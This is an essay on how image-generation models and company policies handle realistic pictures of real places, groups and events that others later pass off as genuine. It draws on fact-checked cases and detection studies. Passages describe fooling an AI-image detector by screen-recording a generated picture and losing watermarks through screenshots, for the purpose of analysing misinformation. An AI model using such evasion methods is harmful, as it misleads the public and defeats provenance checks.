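# How image and text models should handle illustrations likely to be passed off as real

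## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Generative assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini turn a written request into a picture or document within seconds. Some people ask for a realistic scene of a real institution, place or group doing something ordinary. Such a picture can be harmless to make, but after it has been shared a few times, people may present it as proof that the scene happened.

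In a hypothetical request, a user asks for an image that looks like a photo a parent took on a phone. It should show firefighters from the user's own town, which the request names, visiting the local mosque, with the engine parked outside and children trying on helmets. Nothing is wrong with this picture, and nobody in it does anything embarrassing. Fire crews do visit mosques, churches and schools, and the user may want the image for a slide proposing such a visit to the town's interfaith committee.

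Then a committee member who missed the meeting finds the picture in the forwarded slides and posts it in a town group with the words "lovely to see this". The file is unchanged, but it now serves as a claim that this crew went to this mosque. Some readers will be pleased. Others will ask why the crew never came to their church, or why it has time for visits when a station is closing, and the brigade's press office will have to explain a visit that never took place. If the brigade denies the visit, people may view the photographs from its next real open day with some suspicion.

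What should the model have returned? It could have produced the picture as asked, produced it with a label or in another style, asked the user what it was for, or refused.

### Records, passing off and recirculation

A *record* is a picture, recording or document that people treat as evidence that an event took place. The same file can become a record or stop being one, depending on how people use it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of synthetic images used as evidence, distinguishes two uses of a generated scene. It can serve as an illustration or a hypothetical reconstruction, or someone can assert that it shows a real event, in which case other people's decisions start to depend on it.

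*Passing off* means presenting generated content as a genuine record of something that happened. (In English law, the phrase means selling one trader's goods as another's.) The maker can do it, and so can anyone who shares the content later. Someone who believes the content is real can pass it off without lying, as the committee member did with the picture.

*Recirculation* is the sharing of content by people other than its maker, often without the original caption or label. In the example, recirculation caused all the harm. The slide misled nobody in the committee room, because everyone there knew it showed a proposal.

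European law shows why recirculation is hard to regulate. The EU's AI Act requires professional users of AI systems, whom it calls deployers, to label deep fakes, and its definition covers realistic objects, places and events as well as faces and voices. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on the Act's transparency duties that a picture can be a deep fake even if nobody meant to deceive. The test is whether the picture would falsely appear authentic or truthful to the people likely to see it, and an audience that does not expect a genuine record may not be misled. On that reasoning, the fire brigade picture arguably becomes a deep fake only when it moves from the committee room to the town group.

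The duty to label mostly does not cover an image's later spread. The European Commission does not expect deployers to consider how third parties might spread an image beyond the audience the deployers could reasonably foresee, and it gives a corporate newsletter as an example of a limited audience. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, the Act does not apply to a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. This seems fair to a volunteer with a slide, but it means no one has a duty to label an image when it spreads in the way most likely to create a false record.

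### Neighbouring problems

Forged identity papers, payment fraud, sexual deepfakes of real people and hateful imagery are related problems that do more harm and are easier for a model to recognise. Rules forbid them by type. A reviewer can usually recognise a forged passport, for example, without knowing where the file will go next.

The sorting is imperfect. Wu and colleagues note that a document image may be an honest template or a demonstration as well as a fake payment record. But in those fields the recipient can usually check the image against something. Accounts staff can compare a transfer screenshot with the ledger, and a bank can test whether a selfie came from a live person on a known device. Someone scrolling past a picture of a fire engine has no such record at hand. They could call the fire brigade, but few people would do that to check a pleasant picture.

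Fabricated disasters and compromising pictures of politicians are closer to the subject, since they also work by looking like records. But they are obviously alarming, so they attract attention. Wu and colleagues recommend that model providers look hardest at identity cards, corporate notices, clinical scans, crisis scenes and the likenesses of real people. Their list does not include a goodwill visit by firefighters with invented faces. Most of the cases that matter here are similarly unalarming, such as a school assembly, a council notice about bin collections, a charity handing out coats, or a small and peaceful march.

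### Why such requests are hard

Three things combine in the fire brigade request: realism, a real referent and an unremarkable tone.

A watercolour of the visit would persuade nobody that it had taken place, but an image that looks like a phone snapshot could. People expect real snapshots to be a little crooked and badly lit, so making an image less polished can make it more believable. Image models have also become better at imitating photos. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises more natural lighting and better preservation of the subjects in a user's reference photos, so a user could upload a picture of the actual fire station and build the scene around it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which describes the model's safety tests and safeguards, names "heightened realism" as the release's new safety challenge.

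Still, realism is only part of what makes an image deceptive. The European Commission holds that photorealism makes an image more likely to count as a deep fake but does not settle the question. Wu and colleagues argue that even a visually imperfect image can cause a harmful error if the recipient trusts the sender or the site that hosts it. A blurry picture from the committee's own account might deceive more people than a flawless one from a stranger. A model has no information about who will share a picture, or where, when it generates it.

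The referent is the real thing that the picture is about, here a particular brigade, a mosque and the people who worship there. It gives viewers a reason to care and someone to hold responsible for the event. It also supplies true details. Some image models now search the web while generating a picture, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a model may put a real street sign or emblem inside an incident that never happened. A resident who remembers the sign can confirm that it is accurate, but that doesn't show whether the visit happened.

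Leaving out the town's name would help, but perhaps not much, because whoever posts the picture can add the name in the caption. In its guidelines, the European Commission similarly treats a subject as "existing" under the legal definition if it could plausibly exist. The definition also lists "entities" alongside persons, objects, places and events, but the Commission interprets the word to mean animals and other non-human living things. A fire brigade is therefore covered only through its engine, its building, its crew and the supposed event.

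The request gets through because of its tone. In its card, OpenAI reports testing its safeguards in nine categories: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, wrongdoing, and a remainder that includes religious figures, religious satire and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. The mosque visit doesn't fit easily into any of them. OpenAI also says that "sensitive imagery of real people, places or events" violates its rules. The visit isn't sensitive in the ordinary sense of the word, though a broad reading might include it.

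A filter that reacted to the word "mosque" would catch the request for a bad reason. It would stop a friendly picture of Muslims and let through the same picture of a church. A *false block* is the refusal or weakening of a legitimate request. Requests about real groups are especially likely to be falsely blocked, because the words that name the group also appear in the hateful requests that filters exist to stop.

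### Who can act

The model is one of six parties that can act, each at a different moment and with different information. The model has the request and whatever the user said before it. A hosted model, which runs on the company's own servers, also has a *safety stack* around it, the set of checks on prompts, uploaded images and outputs. The product's designers decide which templates to offer, what label a picture carries by default and how easily it can leave the app. With Images 2.5, for instance, OpenAI let people share the prompt along with the picture, so that others can rerun it with their own photos and details. People in different towns could reuse the same prompt for a picture of a fire brigade's visit.

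The user writes the caption and chooses where the picture first appears. A social media platform can show a label or lose it, and can attach a correction. The viewer can look for a second source or ask the brigade. The platform and the viewer see the claim made with the picture, but they usually do not see the request, which might have shown them that the picture began as a proposal. The claim does not yet exist when the model answers, so normally no one in the chain has both.

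Users can't easily tell whether the model or the checks around it stopped them from getting a picture, because either can do so. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports separate figures for the two. OpenAI ran prompts written to produce forbidden images through two modes of the same product. The instant mode produced violating images in 22.0% of generations. The thinking mode, which reasons before it draws and which OpenAI trained to turn such requests into safe ones, did so in 6.7%. After the surrounding checks were applied, the share of safe outcomes was almost the same, at 99.1% and 99.2%. So a company can reach a similar share of safe outcomes by training the model or by filtering its output. The choice matters more for the fire brigade than those totals suggest, because a model can change the picture, which may be what the request calls for, while a filter of this kind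 can only block it or let it through. The test also used prompts that OpenAI already counted as violations, which are the easier part of the problem.

An *open-weight model* has no stack around it, because anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machine, beyond the developer's checks. Wu and colleagues give Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 as an example. Any restraint such a model shows has to come from its training, and a determined user can often train it away. Good behaviour in hosted assistants therefore does little to stop people set on deceiving, but it can do more about people like the committee member, who did not plan to deceive anyone.

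### Rules for customers and rules for models

Companies write two kinds of rules that apply to these requests, and discussions often confuse them. A *usage policy* sets out what customers may do with a company's models. A *behaviour specification* sets out how a model should act; OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the best-known examples.

Suppose a usage policy forbids customers to deceive people with generated pictures. The user with the slide has kept that rule. If anyone breaks it, it will be the person who posts the picture, who may not be a customer at all. The model has to respond earlier, when there is only a request and some chance that the picture will later mislead people. The policy offers almost no guidance on how much that chance should weigh against a useful slide, or on what the model may do short of refusing. Those are matters for a behaviour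 specification, and without one, a company with a sound policy on deception may still not have settled how its model should handle the fire brigade case.

### The scale of image generation

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT Images and the image models it offers developers. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the figure at 4 billion a week by November. The two counts may not cover exactly the same products, since the later one also names Codex, the company's coding agent. Both cover a single company, and many of the images must be drafts that nobody kept.

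At this volume, no person looks at a picture before the user gets it, so the decision depends on trained behaviour and automatic checks, and small error rates produce many errors. If one image in a million were later passed off as a record, that would be 4,000 a week from OpenAI's products alone. If a cautious rule wrongly blocked one request in ten thousand, it would turn away 400,000 legitimate requests a week, assuming one image per request. Both rates are made up, and the real rate of passing off is unknown. Wu and colleagues reviewed the public evidence up to October 2026 and concluded that public reporting cannot measure how common misuse of current models is.

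## How an illustration comes to be taken as a record of a real event

Passing off an illustration as real usually takes more than one person. Someone asks a model for a picture, and someone posts it, perhaps with a caption or label that makes its origin clear. Other people copy the picture without the caption, and one of them attaches a new claim. People who find the claim plausible pass it on, and a correction comes late, if at all. Some cases skip one or two of these steps.

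### Where the model can act

The model has the most influence when it generates the picture, because it determines how the scene looks. Once the user posts the picture, the model can affect how viewers interpret it only through what it put in the file or wrote alongside it. But users also ask assistants to write captions, which gives the model another opportunity to state that the scene is a proposal or a joke.

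Once a model has delivered an illustration, it has little influence over how people present it. A caption is not part of the image file, so anyone who saves the picture and uploads it elsewhere leaves the caption behind, often without meaning to. Words printed inside the picture stay until someone crops them out. The next person to share it then adds a place, a date and perhaps the word "photo", normally without going back to the model.

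A false claim can also spread with the label still in place. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. Chinese authorities detained its publisher even though the post carried an AI label. Viewers could learn from the label how the video was made, but people may overlook a label when the claim is urgent.

Whether people take an illustration as real depends heavily on what they already have reason to believe. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, an account posted a generated picture of the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, halted trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how a picture on social media can affect an organisation's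 decisions. It's possible that nobody at Network Rail was convinced by the picture. After an earthquake, even a small chance of a cracked bridge is a good reason to stop the trains, so a picture can cause disruption just by making damage seem more likely.

A correction takes longer to make than a post because somebody has to find out what happened. When a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread in May 2023, share prices dipped briefly before the official denials took hold, according to Wu and colleagues, though the timing alone doesn't prove the picture caused the dip. A correction may not fully work even on people who see it. Kamali and colleagues cite earlier research showing that false claims kept influencing people who had accepted the correction, and that seeing a false claim once made it seem more accurate later. They also cite a finding that searching online to check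 a false story can make people more likely to believe it.

### The airport agent

On 30 November 2026 an account on X posted a realistic picture of an American airport security agent scanning a passenger. The agent wore a veil that covered her face. The caption was "Irony in a pic."

Two days later, the fact-checking site Lead Stories reported in *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026) that the picture came from OpenAI's tools, after OpenAI's checker found a watermark in it. The fact-check also pointed out mistakes in the picture, including a sign that read "Welcome to United States of America", without the "the". A welcome sign suggests an arrivals hall, where customs officers process travellers, while the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) handles security screening. The patch on the woman's shoulder did not legibly match either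 agency's.

The poster never said that the picture was real. The caption's irony is presumably that a person whose face nobody can see is screening other people, and that would work equally well under a cartoon. But people normally comment on things that exist, so a reader who sees a dry remark beneath what looks like a photograph will tend to assume that the scene took place. The caption could therefore help to pass the picture off as real without containing a false statement.

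We don't know whether anyone intended this. Lead Stories did not identify the maker, who may or may not be the person who posted the picture. The maker could have wanted satire, a provocation, an illustration for an argument about uniforms, or a fake, and might have typed much the same request in each case.

Like the picture of the firefighters at the mosque, this one shows a real institution and a religious group, with no identifiable person and nobody doing anything wrong. But it also touches on an argument about Islam and public institutions, on which many readers have already taken a side. Some would find the scene believable because it fits what they think is happening to the country, and others because they see nothing odd in a Muslim woman working at an airport. Neither group has much reason to look closely at the shoulder patch.

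### A picture for an unconfirmed story

The Paris picture of October 2026 began with a report that may have been true. During a night of rioting on 17 October, Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the French news channel BFMTV, told viewers about messages he was receiving from police officers. One message described an 80-year-old couple who had been robbed at the Place de la République and left almost naked. Rizet did not claim to have seen this, and the live pictures on screen did not show the couple.

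By the next day there was a picture of the couple. An account on X told the story as fact and added that a photo of police helping them was "widely circulating". Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026), published on 19 October, found that this picture also came from OpenAI's tools.

In this case, the sharer explicitly called the image a photo of the couple. If it was already circulating, as the sharer said, then the sharer probably did not make it and may have believed it was real. The maker may only have wanted to illustrate the news, as a newspaper might print a drawing of a crime that nobody photographed.

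The story lost its qualifications as it spread. Rizet told viewers that he was passing on police information, so a careful listener could have taken it as hearsay. A photorealistic picture has no equivalent of "a police source tells me", so people who see one of the couple standing in their underwear are, as far as they know, looking at the real couple.

This also complicates the correction. Lead Stories established that the picture was generated, but still had to call the attack unverified. A reader who sees only the word "fake" may conclude that no robbery happened, which the evidence doesn't support either. The airport case had no underlying report, so showing that the picture was generated settled the matter.

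### Invented scenes from the camps

In January 2026, German memorial sites complained about AI-generated pictures, most of which nobody could check against a particular event. Their open letter, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Gedenkstätten Hamburg, 2026), describes scenes of prisoners reuniting with their liberators and of children crying behind barbed wire. The first signatories included the Arolsen Archives and the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald and Dachau. The Dachau memorial illustrated its own posting of the letter (2026) with a Facebook post called "The Blanket of Strangers", an invented scene set in that camp.

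Allied soldiers liberated camps where children were held behind barbed wire, so a picture of such a moment can be false in every detail and still fit what the viewer rightly believes about the period. The person who shares it is probably moved by it and may see sharing it as an act of remembrance. No town official or press office will issue a statement that the reunion never took place.

The harm comes mostly from the number of such pictures. In *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop" rewriting history* (2026), a memorial official named Wagner described to CBS News images of "well-fed prisoners" that suggest conditions in the camps were not so bad. One such picture might be an accident of how image models draw people, but hundreds could change what younger viewers expect a camp to have looked like, and a genuine photograph might then seem out of place.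 The memorials say that users increasingly question authentic historical documents, although their letter gives no figures.

According to the letter, some of the makers want to blur the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. Others run content farms, which turn out posts in bulk to earn advertising money. *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, likewise says that the pictures provoke strong feelings, which bring clicks, and that the platforms pay for clicks. A content farm can therefore earn money from people who stop and react, even if they don't believe that a particular reunion happened.

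The memorials addressed all five of their demands to the platforms, asking them to look for such content without waiting for complaints, let users report it as misinformation, stop paying the accounts that spread it, label all AI-generated content and remove what lacks a label, and work with memorials and archives on detection. They asked nothing of the companies whose models make the pictures. That makes some sense, because a platform can see that an account has posted forty camp scenes in a week, while a model typically receives one request for a historical illustration, which a history teacher might also send.

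### The Google Earth tool

In all three cases the pictures spread through ordinary social media accounts. Google briefly offered a tool for making such pictures inside a product many people use to check facts. On 30 July 2026 it added its image model Nano Banana 2 to the web version of Google Earth, its atlas of satellite and aerial imagery. A user zoomed in on a place, pressed "create image" and typed what should be there. According to the tool's help page, *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, the tool based the new image on the current map view, and the user could refine the result with further instructions.

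In the launch post, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, product manager Horowitz (2026) suggested five uses. A teacher could show a class Pompeii as it looked in 78 A.D., someone learning about the Statue of Liberty could make an infographic, and a planner could fill an empty lot in Tokyo with shops. A homeowner could try out a lakeside cabin on an actual plot, and a bored user could turn Google's campus into a science-fiction city. Realism was part of the appeal. Horowitz's sample prompt for Pompeii asked for a "hyper-realistic view", and he promised a photorealistic rendering of the cabin.

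Within hours, other people were requesting images of disasters and military sites. Henk van Ess, who researches online investigation methods, added refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza to satellite images. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR, as Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*. NPR's own journalists made images of a fire on Kharg Island, which has a major Iranian oil terminal, and a flood at the US Capitol. An Axios reporter made images of missile sites in Iran and craters in an American air base for *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows an invented Russian missile silo beside a real one, as a test of whether readers can tell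 them apart.

Some of the results were poor. PC Gamer's *Google Earth let me turn my hometown into a warzone* describes a request for tanks on a street near the writer's home that produced some as large as buildings. It also notes that ordinary users could make only a couple of images a day, which limited how far they could improve a bad one.

As safeguards, Google kept the generated pictures out of the map that other people see and marked each one with SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark. It also said it blocked harmful topics, which seems inconsistent with what the testers made. According to the help page, users could not download the pictures or share them outside Google Earth, but anyone could take a screenshot.

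The accounts conflict on whether the images also had a visible mark. Google's help page says every image has one, but Hong (2026), in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*, reports for Fortune that Google used only digital watermarks, so viewers could not immediately see that a picture was generated.

Google first told its critics that anyone unsure about an image could check for the watermark with its Gemini app or its Lens search tool. The Federation of American Scientists objected that this leaves the work to viewers, and that a casual observer won't bother. Van Ess also found a way around detection. PC Gamer reports that he recorded himself making the refugee picture and ran the recording through a commercial detector, which classified it as real with 99.2% certainty. The detector was right in the sense that the recording itself was real, even though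 the refugees in it were not.

Google withdrew the tool on 31 July, a day after the launch. In a statement reproduced in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026), Google said mapping professionals had found useful purposes for the tool, but people were also sharing screenshots that appeared to violate the company's policies. It said it would work on "stronger guardrails" before bringing the tool back.

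It is unclear how many people the tool deceived in its one day, and the number may be very small. Most of the pictures in the press came from people who said openly that they were testing it. Hong writes that users made false images "meant for disinformation", but two of Hong's examples, the nuclear plant in Iran and the refugees at the border, match images van Ess made as a warning. The episode is good evidence that such pictures were easy to make, but much weaker evidence of their effect on viewers.

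### Why the setting matters

In its withdrawal statement, Google conceded that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". One reason for that trust, according to Van Ess in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *How to Plant a Nuclear Plant in Iran*, is that every frame in Google's archive of places has a date, so an investigator can use it to prove when a building appeared or disappeared. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that satellite imagery had been reliable for verification because it is hard to fake. A small number of companies and institutions control the cameras, which are hundreds of miles up.

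When a picture is made inside Google Earth, viewers may extend some of that trust from the streets to the crater, because the streets are real and shown from the usual angle. Van Ess complained that the fake would be "made inside the thing people use to check whether pictures are true". Someone who doubts a picture of a burning building might naturally look the place up on Google Earth, which helps much less if the picture appears to have come from there. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the judgement of people who work with such images, none of whom measured how much more readily viewers believe a picture that appears to come from Google Earth.

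People could fake satellite images before the tool existed, and it mainly made the work quicker. Brumfiel reports that early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian media carried pictures of a damaged American base in Bahrain that someone had apparently made from Google Earth images with Google's AI. Real satellite images later showed that the base was damaged, but in a different way. As in Paris, a false picture accompanied a story that was at least partly true.

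Better filters for harmful topics would probably stop the burning oil terminal. They would do little about the sample requests on Google's own help page, which include a hillside with a small solar farm and a street with more trees and dedicated bike lanes, because a list of harmful topics is unlikely to cover such subjects. But many towns have fought bitterly over bike lanes, and a screenshot of the street picture could convince residents that the council had already started work.

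### Whether viewers can tell

Even careful viewers mostly can't tell when a picture comes from one of the better recent generators. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as damaged goods, receipts and parcels on doorsteps, and had six image models produce a counterpart to each. 136 people without special training each judged 20 pictures, half of them real. Excluding "unsure" answers, they were right 64.8% of the time.

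That average combines very different results for different generators. Participants recognised 93.0% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 52.5% of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, 51.0% of those from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, all close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since released several newer image models. The result is especially relevant here because Tan and colleagues used dull objects in poor light, which are closer to a council notice or a parked fire engine than the faces used in most experiments.

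Participants were right 72.0% of the time in the fastest fifth of their answers and 60.6% in the slowest fifth. This is probably because the hard pictures took longer to judge, but the extra time did not bring people up to the accuracy they had on the easy ones.

Other experiments give very different averages. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people classify pictures from a set of 120, and they averaged 54%. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports an average of about 85% for 1,664 participants, who looked at real portraits and at ones made with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Part of the gap must come from the choice of pictures, since Pavão deliberately picked hard ones.

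How well people spot generated pictures also depends on the model that made them. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators and found that accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but that the more recent and advanced ones did not necessarily fool more people. The scene matters too. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised 58.3% of the generated pictures of everyday life, but only 39.6% of those showing "special scenarios". A single figure for how well people detect generated images would therefore mean very little.

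Video is now at least as difficult. In *DF26* (2026), people identified as fake only 25.2% of the clips from one generator, which animates a still frame into a video. They judged the rest to be real, and did the same for about three quarters of the real clips, so they apparently could not tell the two kinds apart.

Professional experience gives a moderate advantage at best. Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US government intelligence analysts, who were right 72% of the time before training and gained 9 percentage points after half an hour of instruction on the typical flaws of generated images. The experiment took place in 2024 and used pictures from models of the Midjourney and Stable Diffusion generation, so the same instruction might help less with today's images.

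All these participants knew that some of the pictures were generated, and their only task was to find out which. Someone scrolling through a town group has no such task, and one experiment suggests that this difference may matter. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers showed seventeen radiologists a mixture of real and generated X-rays without saying so at first. Only 41% noticed on their own that some of the images made with ChatGPT-4o were AI-generated. Once they knew, they sorted the images with an average accuracy of 75%. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of radiologists and the second is a share of correct answers.

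Some people will ask an assistant instead. Tan and colleagues gave the same images to four AI models and asked them to judge by appearance whether each was real. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they missed most of the fakes from the harder generators. Gemini 3 Pro recognised only 7.0% of the fakes from Google's own Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Newer models may do better. Checking for a watermark is a different method, and it is the one Google meant when it told people to ask Gemini. A user who types "is this real?" may not know whether the answer is based on a watermark check or on the image's appearance.

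### Real pictures dismissed as generated

The opposite error, mistaking a real photograph for a generated one, is about as common in these experiments. Tan and colleagues found that participants rejected 35.8% of the real photographs and accepted 34.6% of the generated ones. They misjudged real receipts most often, calling 51.3% of them synthetic.

The rate outside the laboratory may be lower, because these participants knew they were looking for fakes. But public warnings about generated images put people in a similar frame of mind. In *Bridging the Gap*, many participants also regarded disbelief as the sensible default. When they can't decide, 70.2% of those who had seen everyday scenes and 89.3% of those who had seen special scenarios said they would assume the picture was generated. Their actual answers don't fit this very well. Participants accepted about 80% of the real pictures as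 real, and those who had seen special scenarios also accepted some 60% of the generated ones. Perhaps people were seldom undecided, or perhaps they think of themselves as more suspicious than they are.

Training people to spot fakes can make them worse at recognizing real images. Kamali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which lessons on generated faces raised accuracy on the fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5 points. But in their own half-hour course, most of the analysts' gain came from real photographs, on which they improved by 14.2 points. This may be because the course included some real pictures and warned the analysts not to rely too much on any single clue, but the experiment did not test those features separately.

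The mistakes described so far are honest, but people can also dismiss real evidence on purpose. Researchers call the advantage they get from general doubt the liar's dividend. Van Ess wrote after the Google Earth launch that an official faced with a photograph of a real atrocity can now call it AI. The official doesn't need to use the tool, van Ess added: "He needs everyone to know the tool exists." Godin expects governments to claim more often that real satellite images are fake. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a government whose forces had bombed a school could publish a generated satellite image showing the school still standing. These predictions come from people with relevant experience and fit what the experiments show about viewers, but they don't tell us how often such denials succeed.

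A real photograph is also hard to defend once somebody doubts it. A watermark can show that a picture came from a particular company's generator, but as Wu and colleagues point out, a picture without one may be a camera photo or come from a generator that adds no mark. There may be other satellites, witnesses and official records to confirm a missile strike, but for a school assembly or a visit by firefighters there may be only the one picture and the word of whoever took it.

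Pleasant and trivial fakes can therefore add to the problem even when the people they fool lose nothing. People come to doubt real scenes that resemble the fake, as with the fire brigade's next open day. If a veiled woman does take a job in airport security and a passenger photographs her at work, some people who see the photo will remember the fake from November and assume this one is fake too.

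## What AI companies' rules allow and forbid

The pictures of the airport agent and the elderly couple in Paris both came from OpenAI's tools, so OpenAI's usage policy applied to the people who made them. It is hard to say whether those people broke the policy, because that depends on what they meant to do with the pictures, which nobody else knows, and on how far the policy covers scenes with only invented people. Other companies' policies leave similar doubts, though their wording differs considerably.

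### Content, purpose and representation

Usage policies contain three kinds of rule, and Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* include an example of each. A *content rule* forbids a picture because of what it shows. Midjourney bans gore, such as detached body parts, and a moderator can enforce this by looking only at the picture. A *purpose rule* forbids a picture because of what the user wants it for. Midjourney bans making images for political campaigns, so a user may generate a picture of the town hall for a calendar but not for a candidate's leaflet. A *representation rule* concerns what people later claim about the picture. Midjourney's users must not intentionally mislead recipients about an image's "nature or source", so a user who sends the town hall picture to the local paper as a photograph breaks the rule, even if its content is harmless.

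Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a survey of such policies, separates banned types of content from banned domains of use, which roughly matches the first two kinds of rule. Passing off doesn't fit well into either, because the picture may show nothing objectionable and the user may have had a good purpose. A representation rule describes the problem better, but it governs what people do with the picture after the model has made it. A model can check the picture against a content rule and guess the user's purpose from the request, but it can only estimate what people might do later.

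### Seven companies compared

The rules in the table were current in early December 2026. The newest, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November. The oldest, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), has not changed in almost two years, so it predates the image model that Google added to Google Earth. xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, now issues its rules as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). The table also includes Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which is not specific to images, Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* (2026), and Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), which covers its FLUX image models. Midjourney's guidelines are undated, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, lists a date for them.

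| Company | Date | Clauses closest to passing off | What they turn on | Exceptions for art, education or satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective 20 November 2026 | No use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity"; no "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | Content and likely representation for likeness; purpose for deceit | None |
| Google | Last modified 17 December 2024 | No "deceptive actions"; no claiming that generated content is solely human work "in order to deceive" | Purpose and representation | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or for substantial public benefit |
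| SpaceXSI (xAI) | Effective 14 August 2026 | No fabricating or "materially misrepresenting" documents, records or evidence; no showing a person in a false light | Content and representation | None |
| Anthropic | No date shown | No "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity, or person, or about events" | Content and representation | Clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction, in the impersonation clause only |
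| Midjourney | 11 May 2026, according to ConductAtlas | No intentionally misleading recipients about an image's nature or source; no making images to deceive anyone | Representation and purpose | None |
| Adobe | Updated 15 May 2026 | No disseminating deceptive content "that could lead to real-world harm" | Representation and likely harm | None |
| Black Forest Labs | Revised 4 August 2026 | No content that "falsely represents events, things or people" in a way likely to deceive a reasonable viewer | Content and likely representation | None by subject, but "appropriate or lawful disclosures" make the content acceptable |

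Google's and Midjourney's rules depend heavily on intent. Google includes the words "in order to deceive" in four of its five clauses on misinformation and misrepresentation, and Midjourney's rule on nature and source begins with "intentionally". The committee member who posted the fire brigade picture thought it was real, so the post would not have broken any of these rules even if they applied to everyone who shares a picture.

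Anthropic forbids users to create or disseminate misleading information about groups, entities or events, whether or not they intend to mislead. Read literally, this covers someone who shares a false picture in good faith, though suspending that person's account would be harsh. The clause does cover the right subjects, such as a mosque's congregation (a group), a fire brigade (an entity) and a visit (an event).

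Black Forest Labs' rule depends on what a reasonable viewer would be likely to believe, much like the European Commission's test for a deep fake. The rule applies when someone generates the content, which may be before it has a caption. A phone-style snapshot of a named brigade at the local mosque might therefore break the rule as soon as it is generated, although telling the committee that the picture shows a proposal probably counts as an appropriate disclosure. It is less clear how the rule treats a homeowner who makes a realistic picture of a cabin on an empty plot and shows it to nobody.

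Customers of Black Forest Labs also agree not to "allow others" to use outputs in the forbidden ways. In principle, this makes them responsible for some sharing by other people. But customers can hardly allow a use they don't know about, and the user who made the slide did not know that anyone would post the picture. The other policies in the table have no comparable promise about passing images off as real.

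SpaceXSI's clause mentions records and evidence, but a picture of an everyday scene becomes a fabricated record only when somebody offers it as proof. SpaceXSI also lists the clause among its examples of how to comply with the law, which suggests that the company was thinking of ordinary forgery, such as a fake inspection certificate. Adobe forbids deceptive content only if it could lead to real-world harm, so an image that confuses some residents and takes up a press office's afternoon might not break its rule.

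SpaceXSI, Adobe and Black Forest Labs also forbid customers from removing the marks that show where a file came from. This rule helps against customers who want to hide a picture's origin, but the committee member, who never agreed to any of these policies, could accidentally remove the mark by taking a screenshot.

Only Anthropic mentions satire, and only in its ban on impersonation. Perhaps the others left it out because obvious jokes don't deceive people, but some satire works by looking real for a few seconds. The airport picture, if it was satire, had no label to help people who missed the joke. SpaceXSI's ban on showing a person "in a false light" would cover much political caricature if the company applied it literally.

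Google's exceptions are the broadest. They could cover a history teacher's illustration and the testers who made fake satellite images to show it was possible. When Google withdrew the Google Earth tool, it cited screenshots that appeared to violate its policies. If it meant this policy, the clauses on deception don't clearly apply to any screenshots that came from those testers.

### The gap in OpenAI's policy

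OpenAI's most specific rule on authenticity is its likeness clause, which protects people. A user who wants a convincing photo of a named councillor opening a food bank needs the councillor's consent, because others could take the picture for a real one. The clause doesn't apply if the user asks for the same opening with invented people in front of the real building, although that picture might mislead the town just as much.

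No equivalent clause covers institutions, places or groups. The nearest rule is the ban on deceit, fraud and impersonation. The ban on impersonation would cover a notice that appeared to come from the fire brigade, but not a picture that only showed the brigade. The ban on deceit would cover a user who planned to pass the picture off as real, but probably not one who only made a slide with it.

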